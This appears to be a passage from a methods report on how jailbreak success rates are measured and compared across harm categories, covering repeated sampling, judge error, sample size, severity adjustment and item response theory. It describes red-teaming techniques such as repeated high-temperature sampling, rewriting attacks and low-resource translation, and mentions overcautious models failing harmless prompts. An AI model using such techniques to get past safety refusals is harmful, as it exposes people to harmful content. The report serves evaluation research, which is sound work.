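Chouldechova and colleagues accept category comparisons in one situation, when the prompts in each category are a representative sample of the harmful requests that people actually send to a deployed model. The rates then measure the share of those requests that the model fulfils in each category. A company could use them to identify the categories in which its users are most likely to get a harmful response.

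Prompt difficulty still differs between categories in such a sample, but the difference is now part of what the company wants to measure. If people disguise requests for help with crime more carefully than requests for adult content, the model will probably fulfil more of the crime requests, and the company should know that.

The comparison doesn't show that the model is inherently weaker on crime. On another service running the same model, users might disguise their requests for adult content instead, which could reverse the order of the two categories. A rate per request also leaves out the number of requests and the severity of the harm. A category with a 2% rate and a million requests produces more harmful responses than one with a 20% rate and a thousand requests.

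The questions in Chu and colleagues' study come from older datasets and a language model, so this exception doesn't cover them.

### How more attempts can reverse a ranking

Giving two categories the same number of extra attempts can widen, narrow or reverse the gap between them. If each attempt with a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A category's expected attack success rate is the average of this probability over its prompts.

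Suppose that on each attempt, every prompt in category A succeeds with probability 0.05, while in category B a fifth of the prompts succeed with probability 0.5 and the rest never do.

| Attempts per prompt | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

With one attempt, B's success rate is twice A's. By the fifth attempt A has overtaken B, and after fifty almost every prompt in A has succeeded at least once. B's rate can never exceed 20%, because the other 80% of its prompts always get a safe response. Both rankings of risk are correct, the first for someone who asks once and the second for someone who keeps trying.

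The reversal depends on how the probabilities vary within each category. If every prompt in A had probability 0.05 and every prompt in B had probability 0.10, B would still have the higher rate after any number of attempts. A table of average one-attempt rates doesn't show this variation, so it is not enough to predict the ranking after fifty attempts.

Chu and colleagues averaged results from very different numbers of attempts. The plain questions got one response each. Some attacks used a fixed template, while others could revise a prompt up to 50 times and needed only one success.

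Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeating a question, without any jailbreak, could produce a harmful response. They sent the 160 plain questions to Llama 2 7B Chat and collected 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the model's choice of words very random. The judge flagged at least one response as harmful for 83% of the questions. Chu and colleagues had measured 31% for this model with one response per question at a temperature of 0.01, and 88% with their most successful attack. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone may produce harmful responses to about as many questions as the best of the 17 methods.

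A related experiment with 100 other prompts and the larger Llama 2 13B Chat shows why. As the temperature increased, the one-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many prompts but increased it from almost zero to a small value for others. With repeated attempts, that small chance was enough to make at least one success likely, as in category A.

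The 83% may still be too high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to the same Llama 2 model 100 times each, at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The share of requests counted as successes was 100% with a search for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model given detailed instructions, and about 42% in an informal check by one of the team. Some of the flagged responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Chouldechova and colleagues used a classifier from the same earlier study as this trained classifier, and their temperature of 2.0 probably produces more incoherent text than 0.8. Even an increase to about 42% is large, though, because none of the 50 requests had succeeded on a single attempt under any of the three judges.

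Nguyen and colleagues also found a reversal in practice, but between attack methods rather than categories. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When the team limited both to five responses per request, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The limit also allowed the rewriting attack only one search instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

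### Judges that make more mistakes in some categories

Rearranging the formula for judge errors, in which α is the true rate and TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and safe responses that the judge flags, gives

expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

In this form it shows that the measured rate can't be expected to fall below the false positive rate, however safe the model is. False positives therefore matter most when harmful responses are rare. If two categories both have a true rate of 5%, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful responses in each but wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses in one and 12% in the other, the expected rates are

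0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.4%

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.95 = 15.9%

In the category with the higher rate, more than two thirds of the flagged responses are safe.

If researchers know both error rates for each category, they can calculate the true rate: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). The judge's accuracy alone is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes mostly false positives on the first model and mostly false negatives on the second. The same could happen with two categories.

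Chu and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of three people on 640 responses and found 94.84% agreement, compared with 75.63% for a search for set phrases. That is good overall, but the 33 disagreements could be spread evenly, at about two per category, or concentrated in a few categories, where they would matter a great deal. The check tested whether the judge could recognise an answer to the question, not whether the answer broke a policy.

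Repeated attempts make at least one false positive much more likely. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, and the judge's mistakes are independent across responses. With a false positive rate of 2%, the chance that the judge flags at least one of 50 responses is 64%. With a rate of 12%, it is 99.8%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a judge may misread every response to a certain prompt in the same way. The effect would then be smaller.

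### How a marking guide changed the rates

In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce judge errors by writing a separate marking guide for each of 200 harmful questions. Each guide lists the specific items and steps an attacker would need, 4.3 on average, and a language model checks which ones appear in the response. The score is the share of these that the response contains, and the attack success rate is the average score. Some attack methods had published rates above 90% on other benchmarks, but the best method averaged about 30% on this one.

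Fewer judging errors explain only part of that drop. A response that covers half of the points now counts as half a success, whereas most earlier judges would have counted it as either a full success or a failure. Huang and colleagues also rewrote most of the questions. The 90% and the 30% therefore estimate different quantities, and the difference between them does not show how much the older judges inflated success rates.

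Better evidence about the judges comes from a set of responses that had failed to help the attacker. HarmBench's judging method flagged 64% of the responses that only rephrased the question, but 13% of those that gave only general advice. A search for refusal phrases flagged 88% and 36%, and the marking guides reduced the figures to 5% and 9%. (A language model selected the failed responses, and a few did contain some harmful information, so the percentages are approximate.)

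A judge's false positive rate therefore depends on how a model avoids helping. If a model tends to rephrase questions about one topic and offer general advice about another, the judge will inflate the first topic's rate more. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case among attack methods. When they translated 150 requests into languages with little training data, the refusal-phrase search counted 144 successes, but their language-model judge counted only 4. In a check of 50 of the translated responses, 31 just translated the request back into English.

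Huang and colleagues put political and professional-advice questions in a separate set, because some developers' models answer them without a jailbreak. Their main set of 180 questions includes only those that all the tested models refused without a jailbreak, so every category in it starts from a rate of zero on plain questions. This doesn't make the categories equally difficult, because unanimous refusals don't show how easy a question is.

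In the later version of the paper by Huang and colleagues, the topic figures are contributions to the overall rate, although the table presents them as attack success rates. For the attacks that appear in both versions, the later figures match the earlier ones multiplied by the number of questions in the topic and divided by 12, the average number per topic. The earlier version reported the highest average rate for copyright (21%) and the lowest for terrorism (8%). In the later version, financial crime is highest at 30% and copyright is eleventh at 6.5%. Financial crime rose to the top largely because it has 27 questions, while copyright has four.

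### What ten questions can show

With ten questions in a category, each one changes a model's rate by ten percentage points. If the ten are a random sample of the questions the category could have included, and each gets one attempt, the exact 95% confidence intervals are very wide.

| Harmful responses out of 10 | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 1 | 10% | 0–45% |
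| 3 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 5 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 9 | 90% | 55–100% |

With ten questions in each category, a model that gives eight harmful responses in one category and five in another has a 30-point gap. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.35 for this gap, which means that differences at least that large would be common if the true rates were equal. The gap has to be at least five or six questions to be significant at the usual 5% level.

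Chu and colleagues' category averages are less precise than they look, because the 1,330 results in each come from the same ten questions, tested on 133 pairings of a model with an attack. If the average success rates of questions in a category have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% margin of error for the category is about 21 points, even with unlimited models and attacks. Chance in the choice of questions could then easily explain the gap between political activities (70%) and adult content (64%), but not the gap between the plain political questions (86%) and the plain illegal-activity questions (3%).

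Small samples are even less informative when a model gives no harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly such a result favours a low harm rate over one twice as high. If the two rates are p/2 and p, n safe responses multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

When p is 1%, ten safe responses reduce those odds by only 5%. It takes 138 to halve them and 458 to cut them to a tenth. Even when p is 10%, ten safe responses don't quite halve the odds, so a category with a perfect score could still have a true rate of 10%.

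## Matching prompts by severity across four harm categories

Chu and colleagues had no independent measure of how extreme each of their questions was. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a study carried out at Microsoft, includes one. People rated the severity of 1,250 prompts and of the response to each. Severity here means how harmful the text itself is, regardless of how models handle it.

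Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover four harm categories (sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). GPT-5.1 answered 961 of them and GPT-4 the other 289, with content filters switched off. Annotators then rated each prompt and response separately in all four categories. Two people independently rated 571 of the prompt-response pairs and settled their disagreements with two more reviewers. One of the original annotators then rated the rest.

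The study compares categories mainly by persistence, the share of harmful prompts that received a response harmful in the same category. This is an attack success rate with one attempt per prompt, and any rating above safe counts as harmful.

| Harm category | Harmful prompts (low / medium / high) | Harmful responses to them | Persistence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 189 (38 / 43 / 108) | 47 | 24.9% | 19–31% |
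| Self-harm | 106 (25 / 47 / 34) | 12 | 11.3% | 7–19% |
| Violence | 230 (53 / 71 / 106) | 19 | 8.3% | 5–13% |
| Hate | 329 (120 / 113 / 96) | 24 | 7.3% | 5–11% |

The rate for sexual content is 13.6 percentage points above the rate for self-harm, the next category, with an interval of about 3 to 24 points after adjusting for three comparisons. Each prompt drew only one response, so the interval accounts for variation between prompts, which Contreras's significance test did not. It can't account for the habits of the people who wrote the prompts. They wrote them to fill a grid of categories and severity levels, so the rates don't estimate how often real users get harmful responses.

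The two models did not answer the same prompts, though the paper's appendix describes the assignment as random, which would make the two sets similar on average. If more of one category's prompts had gone to the model that gave harmful responses more often, that category's rate of harmful responses would have risen for that reason alone. This is probably a minor problem, because the two models' rates were almost equal after adjustment for prompt severity, at 11.8% for GPT-4 and 11.2% for GPT-5.1.

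A more serious concern is that the categories' rates combine low-, medium- and high-severity prompts in different proportions. High-severity prompts made up 57% of the harmful prompts in sexual content and 29% in hate.

### Adjusting for the mix of severities

A different mix of prompts can by itself create a gap between categories, as it could with HarmBench's direct and contextual requests. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 20% of low-severity prompts and 5% of high-severity prompts in both category A and category B. If 80% of A's prompts are low-severity and only 20% of B's are, the overall rate of harmful responses is 17% for A and 8% for B.

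| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, low-severity prompts | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful responses, high-severity prompts | 5% | 5% |
| Mix of prompts (low / high) | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 |
| Overall rate | 17% | 8% |
| Standardised rate, equal weights | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A's overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, and B's is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. The model treats the two categories identically at each level, yet A looks twice as bad. Standardisation removes this difference by applying the same weights to both categories:

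standardised rate = w_low × (rate on low-severity prompts) + w_high × (rate on high-severity prompts)

With equal weights, both categories come to 12.5%. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

The choice of weights doesn't matter in this example, but it can decide the ranking when one category has the higher rate at one level and the lower rate at another. If A's rates were 30% and 5%, and B's were 15% at both levels, equal weights would give 17.5% for A and 15% for B. Weights of 20% and 80% would give 10% for A and 15% for B. An analyst should therefore publish the rate at each level as well as the standardised figure. Nguyen and colleagues similarly point out that the average over a whole benchmark depends on whether every request or every category gets equal weight.

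Hu and colleagues standardised by severity only when comparing the two models, but the totals in their tables also allow a rough adjustment when comparing categories. In sexual content, 47 harmful prompts drew harmful responses. The response was as severe as the prompt in 36 cases, more severe in six and less severe in five. Annotators rated only six sexual responses as high-severity. High-severity prompts can therefore account for at most 11 of the 47 cases, six with high-severity responses and five with less severe ones. At least 36 must have come from the 81 low- and medium-severity prompts. The same reasoning gives a range for each of the other categories.

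| Harm category | Persistence, low and medium severity | Persistence, high severity | Standardised, half weight to each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 44–58% | 0–10% | 27–29% |
| Self-harm | 13–17% | 0–9% | 8–11% |
| Violence | 15% | 0–1% | 8% |
| Hate | 7–10% | 0–7% | 5–7% |

The adjustment slightly raises the rate for sexual content, because that category has the largest share of high-severity prompts, which were less likely to draw harmful responses. So the severity mix doesn't explain the gap. Pooling the low and medium levels is unlikely to explain it either, since low-severity prompts make up 47% of the pooled group for sexual content and 35% to 52% for the other categories.

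Researchers can also fix the mix of harm levels in advance. For *CARES*, a medical safety benchmark, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had four language models write equal numbers of prompts at four harm levels for each of eight principles, such as patient privacy and health misinformation. This produced 6,400 prompts, 200 for each combination of principle and level, before the team removed near-duplicates and added disguised versions. Models scored about equally well on the eight principles, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark's difficulty is reasonably balanced. But similar scores could also come from harder prompts on principles where models are safer. Equal numbers at each harm level rule this out only if prompts at the same level are equally difficult across principles.

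### Why severity is a poor guide to difficulty

A person can rate a prompt's severity by reading it, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated difficulty from models' responses.

In Hu and colleagues' study, the most severe prompts were often easier to answer safely than milder ones. At most 10% of the high-severity sexual prompts drew a harmful response, compared with at least 44% of the milder ones. For violence, the figures were at most 1% and about 15%. This is probably because a flagrant request is easy to recognize as harmful, while a milder one may have an innocent purpose.

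*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) found a similar pattern on one older model, Vicuna 13B. Its questions cover seven topics at eight levels of harm, and all begin with "How to" to keep the grammar the same. The most harmful questions succeeded less often when asked plainly or with simpler jailbreaks, but the strongest attacks worked at almost every level. The relationship between severity and difficulty therefore depends on the attack as well as the prompt. The benchmark's 56 questions are too few to show whether this relationship is the same for every topic.

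Models can refuse prompts more reliably in a severe harm category than in a milder one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, found that they declined 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of requests for specialised advice. A benchmark that treated severe prompts as difficult would overestimate the difficulty of its most severe categories.

According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one model complied far less often when the same requests were worded more bluntly. If one category's annotators tend to write bluntly and another's tend to write indirectly, matching the prompts by severity won't make them equally hard.

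Prompts that Hu and colleagues' annotators rated safe sometimes drew harmful responses. Of the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts, 32 followed prompts rated safe in every category. That is 8% of the 396 safe prompts, which is higher than the rate of violent responses to high-severity violence prompts. One of the 32 prompts stated a fact about the thumbscrew, a historical torture device. The model confirmed the fact and explained how the device injured people, and annotators rated the explanation as medium-severity violence.

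Many readers would call that response a good answer to a history question. The rating reflects how much detail the response gives about violence, and a museum guide could receive the same rating. Of the 32 responses, 29 were rated low severity and none reached high severity.

The sexual content category has a similar problem. In one published example, a user describes bondage equipment they enjoy, and GPT-5.1 replies with advice on using it safely. Annotators rated the prompt medium and the response high, so the exchange counts as persistent harm. By contrast, one high-severity hate prompt is just an insult, with no request for the model to refuse, and GPT-5.1 passed by offering to help. A few examples don't show how common such cases are, but if they are common, some of the gap between sexual content and hate comes from what the prompts ask for and what counts as harm on the scale.

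OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rates severity differently, on four levels that combine the worst harm a response could cause with the likelihood of that harm. The bondage advice would probably get a low rating, since it is meant to prevent injury. Two researchers using the two scales could therefore match the same prompts and responses by severity and reach different conclusions about which category is worse.

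A scoring rule can also make severity look like difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that the harmless prompts and the most harmful ones were the hardest, and suggest that disguising the prompts made the two kinds difficult to tell apart. But their Safety Score becomes stricter as harm increases. A cautious answer that stops short of refusal gets full credit at level 1, half at level 2 and none at level 3. It also gets none at level 0, where the model should simply help. A model that answered every prompt cautiously would therefore score zero at both extremes, which is enough to make them look hardest.

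### How an automatic grader reverses the ranking

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the same 1,250 responses, using Microsoft's public definitions of the severity levels. Comparing its ratings with the human graders' ratings shows how much the ranking of categories depends on the judge.

| Harm category | Harmful responses, human ratings | Missed by GPT-5 | Wrongly flagged by GPT-5 | Harmful responses, GPT-5 ratings |
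|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 58 | 34 | 23 | 47 |
| Hate | 37 | 19 | 49 | 67 |
| Violence | 33 | 12 | 118 | 139 |
| Self-harm | 18 | 11 | 43 | 50 |

Sexual content has the largest number of harmful responses of the four categories according to the human ratings. GPT-5 flagged the fewest responses in that category and almost three times as many in violence. The formula for judge errors accounts for this reversal, since GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 10% of the responses without violence but only 2% of those without sexual content.

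Many of the wrongly flagged responses only used words associated with harm, for example in a refusal or in advice to someone in crisis. Among educational and historical explanations, the grader flagged some harmless ones and missed some harmful ones. Adding examples from the study's own data to the grader's instructions did not solve the problem.

In the study's public check, six models answered the same 600 prompts, 450 from XSTest and 150 from Do-Not-Answer, and GPT-5 also did all the labelling. Sexual content again had the highest persistence, at 27.1%, followed by violence at 20.6%, hate at 7.3% and self-harm at 2.3%. Hu and colleagues present this as support for the direction of their main result but do not claim that the rates are comparable.

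The support is weaker than the similarity between 27.1% and 24.9% suggests. The 27.1% comes from 96 prompt–response pairs, but these cover only 16 prompts, each answered by six models. With so few prompts, chance could easily produce the 6.5-point lead over violence. However, GPT-5's errors may have narrowed the lead if it again missed many sexual responses and wrongly flagged many violent ones. The violence rate also rose from 8.3% in the main study to 20.6%, which suggests that the figures depend heavily on the prompts and the grader.

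### Rating prompts before any model answers them

*PLURIHARMS*, a benchmark of human judgments about harm, offers a finer scale than four severity levels. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eleven variants of each of 5,692 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, ranging from completely benign (0.0) to unambiguously harmful (1.0). The variants of a prompt stay on one topic while the request becomes more specific, more clearly harmful or more widely objectionable. A search program then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts to cover a wide range of topics and include a high share of borderline cases.

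One hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate response. The intended harm levels correlated at 0.59 with these ratings. The language model therefore put the prompts in roughly the right order, but its levels are too imprecise to replace human ratings when matching individual prompts.

People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Those who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower ones. An average rating of 60 could mean that most people rated the prompt near 60, or that some thought it was harmless and others thought it was very dangerous. Two categories matched on average ratings could still differ in how much people disagree about their prompts, and perhaps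 in how consistently developers train models to refuse them.

The ratings also varied with the type of harm. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime tended to get higher ratings than those involving social or psychological harm. Matching these categories on severity could therefore mean comparing the mildest prompts about child safety with the most extreme ones about social harm, and neither group would be typical of its category.

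Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test how well AI systems predict people's ratings, and found that examples of a person's earlier ratings improved the predictions. They did not compare how often models give harmful responses in different categories.

Another approach is to rate what a task requires of a model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rating guides for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and understanding other people's beliefs. Each guide defines levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with example questions at every level. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks.

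The team then tested 15 language models and used the fall in each model's success rate as demand rose to estimate its ability on a scale. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where a model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, and the ratings show the likely reason. Because the demand levels come from the guides, they don't change when researchers add or remove models. This would be useful for a safety benchmark, where estimates of difficulty otherwise depend on which models are tested.

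The 18 scales cover knowledge, capabilities and features such as how unusual a question is. None is a harm category, and Zhou and colleagues mention safety only as a possible extension. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extended the method from abilities to tendencies, which can be too strong as well as too weak. In their model, success is likely when a model's tendency θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

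P(success) = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − b₁))) × (1 + exp(−a(b₂ − θ)))]

Here *a* sets how sharply success falls at the two limits, and *A* adjusts the curve so that its peak is 1. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model. That simpler model may be enough for harmful prompts alone, where more caution generally looks better. The upper limit matters when a benchmark also includes harmless prompts, as CARES does, because an overcautious model will fail those.

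Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Like Zhou and colleagues, they did not use their ratings to compare harm categories.

Scales for safety prompts would need to rate what makes a request hard to answer safely, such as how explicit its purpose is, how plausible an innocent reading is and how well the harm is disguised. Rating each category on its own scale would not be enough to make the categories comparable. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which rates job tasks in a similar way, does not assume that level 4 on its working-memory scale is equivalent to level 4 on its scale for understanding other minds. Level 4 for self-harm might likewise not be equivalent to level 4 for cybercrime.

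## Item response models fitted to whole safety benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 applied item response theory to whole safety benchmarks to estimate prompt difficulty from models' responses instead of ratings. Neither was designed to compare harm categories, but such a comparison would need the same calibration.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, by Fabio Spagliardi and colleagues, covers six benchmarks. The team took results for 77 to 82 models from the HELM Safety leaderboard for AIR-Bench 2024, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and 1,000 of the Anthropic dialogues. It tested 29 models itself on two multiple-choice benchmarks, SafetyBench (11,435 questions on seven safety topics) and the biology part of WMDP (1,273 questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon). The testing took about a day and cost about $100.

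Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected all their own responses by sending 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to as many as 192 chat models and recording one response per prompt from each model. Five benchmarks consist of harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests whether changes in style get past a model's refusals. The other three are OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs) and Health-ORSC (health-related requests).

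### From responses to difficulty estimates

Researchers first have to score each response as a one or a zero. For the HELM benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues gave a one only if the judge put the response in its top safety category, so a slightly flawed answer and a full set of harmful instructions both count as zero. On WMDP, a correct answer counts as zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave a one to whatever each benchmark rewards, which on OR-Bench-Hard is answering the request.

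A good fit does not show that the fitted ability is safety, because the formula works the same way whatever a score of 1 stands for. A model with high "safety ability" on WMDP, for example, may simply know little biology. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, found that WMDP scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and had no significant correlation with safety.

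The next step is to remove prompts that can't be calibrated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped prompts that had no valid scores or on which every model scored the same, which left 5,067. Do-Not-Answer shrank the most, from 939 questions to 802. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) similarly dropped 8% of the questions in seven other benchmarks because every chatbot gave the same answer. Safety questions made up a large share of the dropped questions.

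Removing prompts on which every model gives the same result has little effect on model rankings, but it discards evidence about how categories compare. If every model refuses half of the prompts about one kind of harm, those are the easiest prompts in the category, and the calibration describes only the harder half.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then estimated difficulty and discrimination by a method called marginal maximum likelihood. It assumes that the abilities of the models in the cohort follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of one model's whole row of responses is an average over that distribution:

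P(row) = ∫ [∏ P(x_j | θ, a_j, b_j)] φ(θ) dθ

Here x_j is the model's score on prompt j, the product runs over all the prompts in the benchmark, and φ is the normal density. Once the program has found the values of a and b that make all the rows together most probable, it holds them fixed and finds each model's most probable ability, which satisfies

θ = Σ a_j (x_j − P_j(θ))

P_j(θ) is the predicted probability of a safe response to prompt j. The difference in brackets is positive when the model does better than predicted and negative when it does worse. Each difference is weighted by the prompt's discrimination, so a harmful response to a prompt with a discrimination of 2 lowers the estimate about four times as much as one to a prompt with a discrimination of 0.5. Spagliardi and colleagues calculated abilities in the same way but estimated the prompts' parameters by variational inference,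 a faster, approximate method.

Both teams chose the two-parameter model because prompts differ so much in how well they separate one AI model from another. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' fits, discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark.

Two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity give different results for this choice. On AdvBench, the two-parameter model needs about 520 more parameters than Rasch's. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies a penalty of two points per parameter, and the two-parameter model still scores better by 1,005 points. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies a penalty per parameter equal to the logarithm of the number of AI models, about 5.1 points, and Rasch's model scores better by 632. Rasch's model has the better BIC on seven of the eight benchmarks.

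Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to BIC's heavy penalty on extra parameters and point out that equal discrimination contradicts the tenfold spread. That is a fair reason to keep the two-parameter model for a benchmark as a whole. But the BIC result is also a reason for caution about individual prompts, because about 170 responses provide little evidence about any one prompt's discrimination.

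The team also tried adding a third parameter, a minimum chance of passing that applies even to the weakest model. It improved the AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because the judge is lenient on some prompts.

### Why small pools of models need priors

When few models are tested, it may happen that every model above a certain ability passes a prompt and every model below it fails. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. The estimated difficulty can also diverge when nearly all the models pass a prompt or nearly all fail it.

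The remedy is a prior, a distribution that makes extreme values less probable before any responses are considered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put one on each prompt's discrimination and another on a quantity closely related to its difficulty. To check the effect, they split the models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other half.

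| Benchmark | Discrimination retained, no priors | Discrimination retained, with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the "best" prompts was due to chance. Even with priors, the top prompts lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination in the second half of the data. Priors improved the agreement between the two halves, but that improvement overstates how much more accurate the estimates became. A prior pulls the estimates in both halves towards the same central value, so they agree more even if the responses contain no extra information.

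The results also depend on the estimation method. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods under 18,000 simulated conditions based on real benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and prompt estimates when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Spagliardi and colleagues' fits are at risk of being unreliable for both reasons, since they used variational inference on 29 to 82 models, most of them bunched near the top on some benchmarks.

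Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Thirty-six of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had closely matching patterns of right and wrong answers.

### What ability estimates add near the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that fitted abilities can separate models whose raw scores are almost the same. On the Anthropic dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06 logits. Two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ in ability by nearly five logits.

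On 1,000 dialogues, those two scores correspond to 43 harmful responses and 1 harmful response. The ability scale stretches the difference between such small counts, as a simplified calculation shows. If all the prompts are equally difficult, each has a discrimination of 1, and there is no prior, then a model's ability, measured relative to the prompts' difficulty, is the logarithm of its odds of a safe response.

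| Harmful responses out of 1,000 | Ability (logits) | Drop in ability after one more | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 4.60 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Converting the two percentages to log-odds puts the models 3.8 logits apart, without any information about individual prompts. A second harmful response would make the safest model look about 0.7 logits less safe, nearly thirty times the effect of a 44th on the other model.

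The model with one harmful response is clearly safer than the model with 43. Models with one and five harmful responses are much harder to separate, although they differ by 1.6 logits in the table. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, an exact test for paired responses gives a p-value of about 0.22. A judge that wrongly flags 0.4% of safe responses would add four failures on average, enough to raise the count from one to five.

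The full model, which includes a prior on ability, has the standard error

SE = 1 / √(1 + Σ a_j² P_j(1 − P_j))

where the 1 under the root comes from the prior. If a model is almost certain to answer a prompt safely, P_j(1 − P_j) is close to zero and the prompt adds almost nothing to the sum. A saturated benchmark therefore contains little information about the safest models, and the fitted scale can't make up for that.

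Fitting also did not change the order of the models much. The rank correlation between estimated ability and raw score was at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks. When every model has answered every prompt, estimated ability is largely the raw score on a different scale. The estimate is more useful when models have answered different prompts, because it accounts for which prompts each model received.

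Both teams used this property to shorten the tests. On AIR-Bench 2024, six prompts chosen to suit each model ranked new models almost the same way as the full set of 5,694 (a correlation of 0.91). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about ten prompts for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard. Choosing prompts this way doesn't always help, since Spagliardi and colleagues found that random prompts did just as well on HarmBench. Six prompts can't cover AIR-Bench's 314 categories, so a test this short can't be used to compare them.

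### What an ability of zero means

Fitted abilities look like measurements on a common scale, but the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. Take any number m and any positive number s, and change every ability, difficulty and discrimination in a benchmark as follows:

θ′ = (θ − m) / s

b′ = (b − m) / s

a′ = s × a

Then a′(θ′ − b′) = a(θ − b), so every predicted probability stays the same. Land and Bikel fix the scale by pushing the mean ability towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues get much the same result by assuming that ability follows a standard normal distribution on each benchmark.

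Suppose a cohort of models answers 95% of the prompts in benchmark A safely and 60% of those in benchmark B. If an analyst fits an item response model to each benchmark separately, the average model has an ability of about 0 on both. A model with an ability of 1 on both is one standard deviation above the cohort's average, but it may give far more harmful responses on B. The fits don't show whether B has harder prompts or whether all the models are weaker in the area it tests.

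Fitting each harm category separately would have the same limitation. It could show that a model is weaker on self-harm than other models are, which is useful to its developer, but without an anchor it couldn't show that the model is weaker on self-harm than on cybercrime.

A model's estimated ability also depends on the other models in the cohort. If the analyst adds fifty safer models and refits the benchmark, the average rises and an unchanged model gets a lower ability estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that future models and new settings will need their own calibration.

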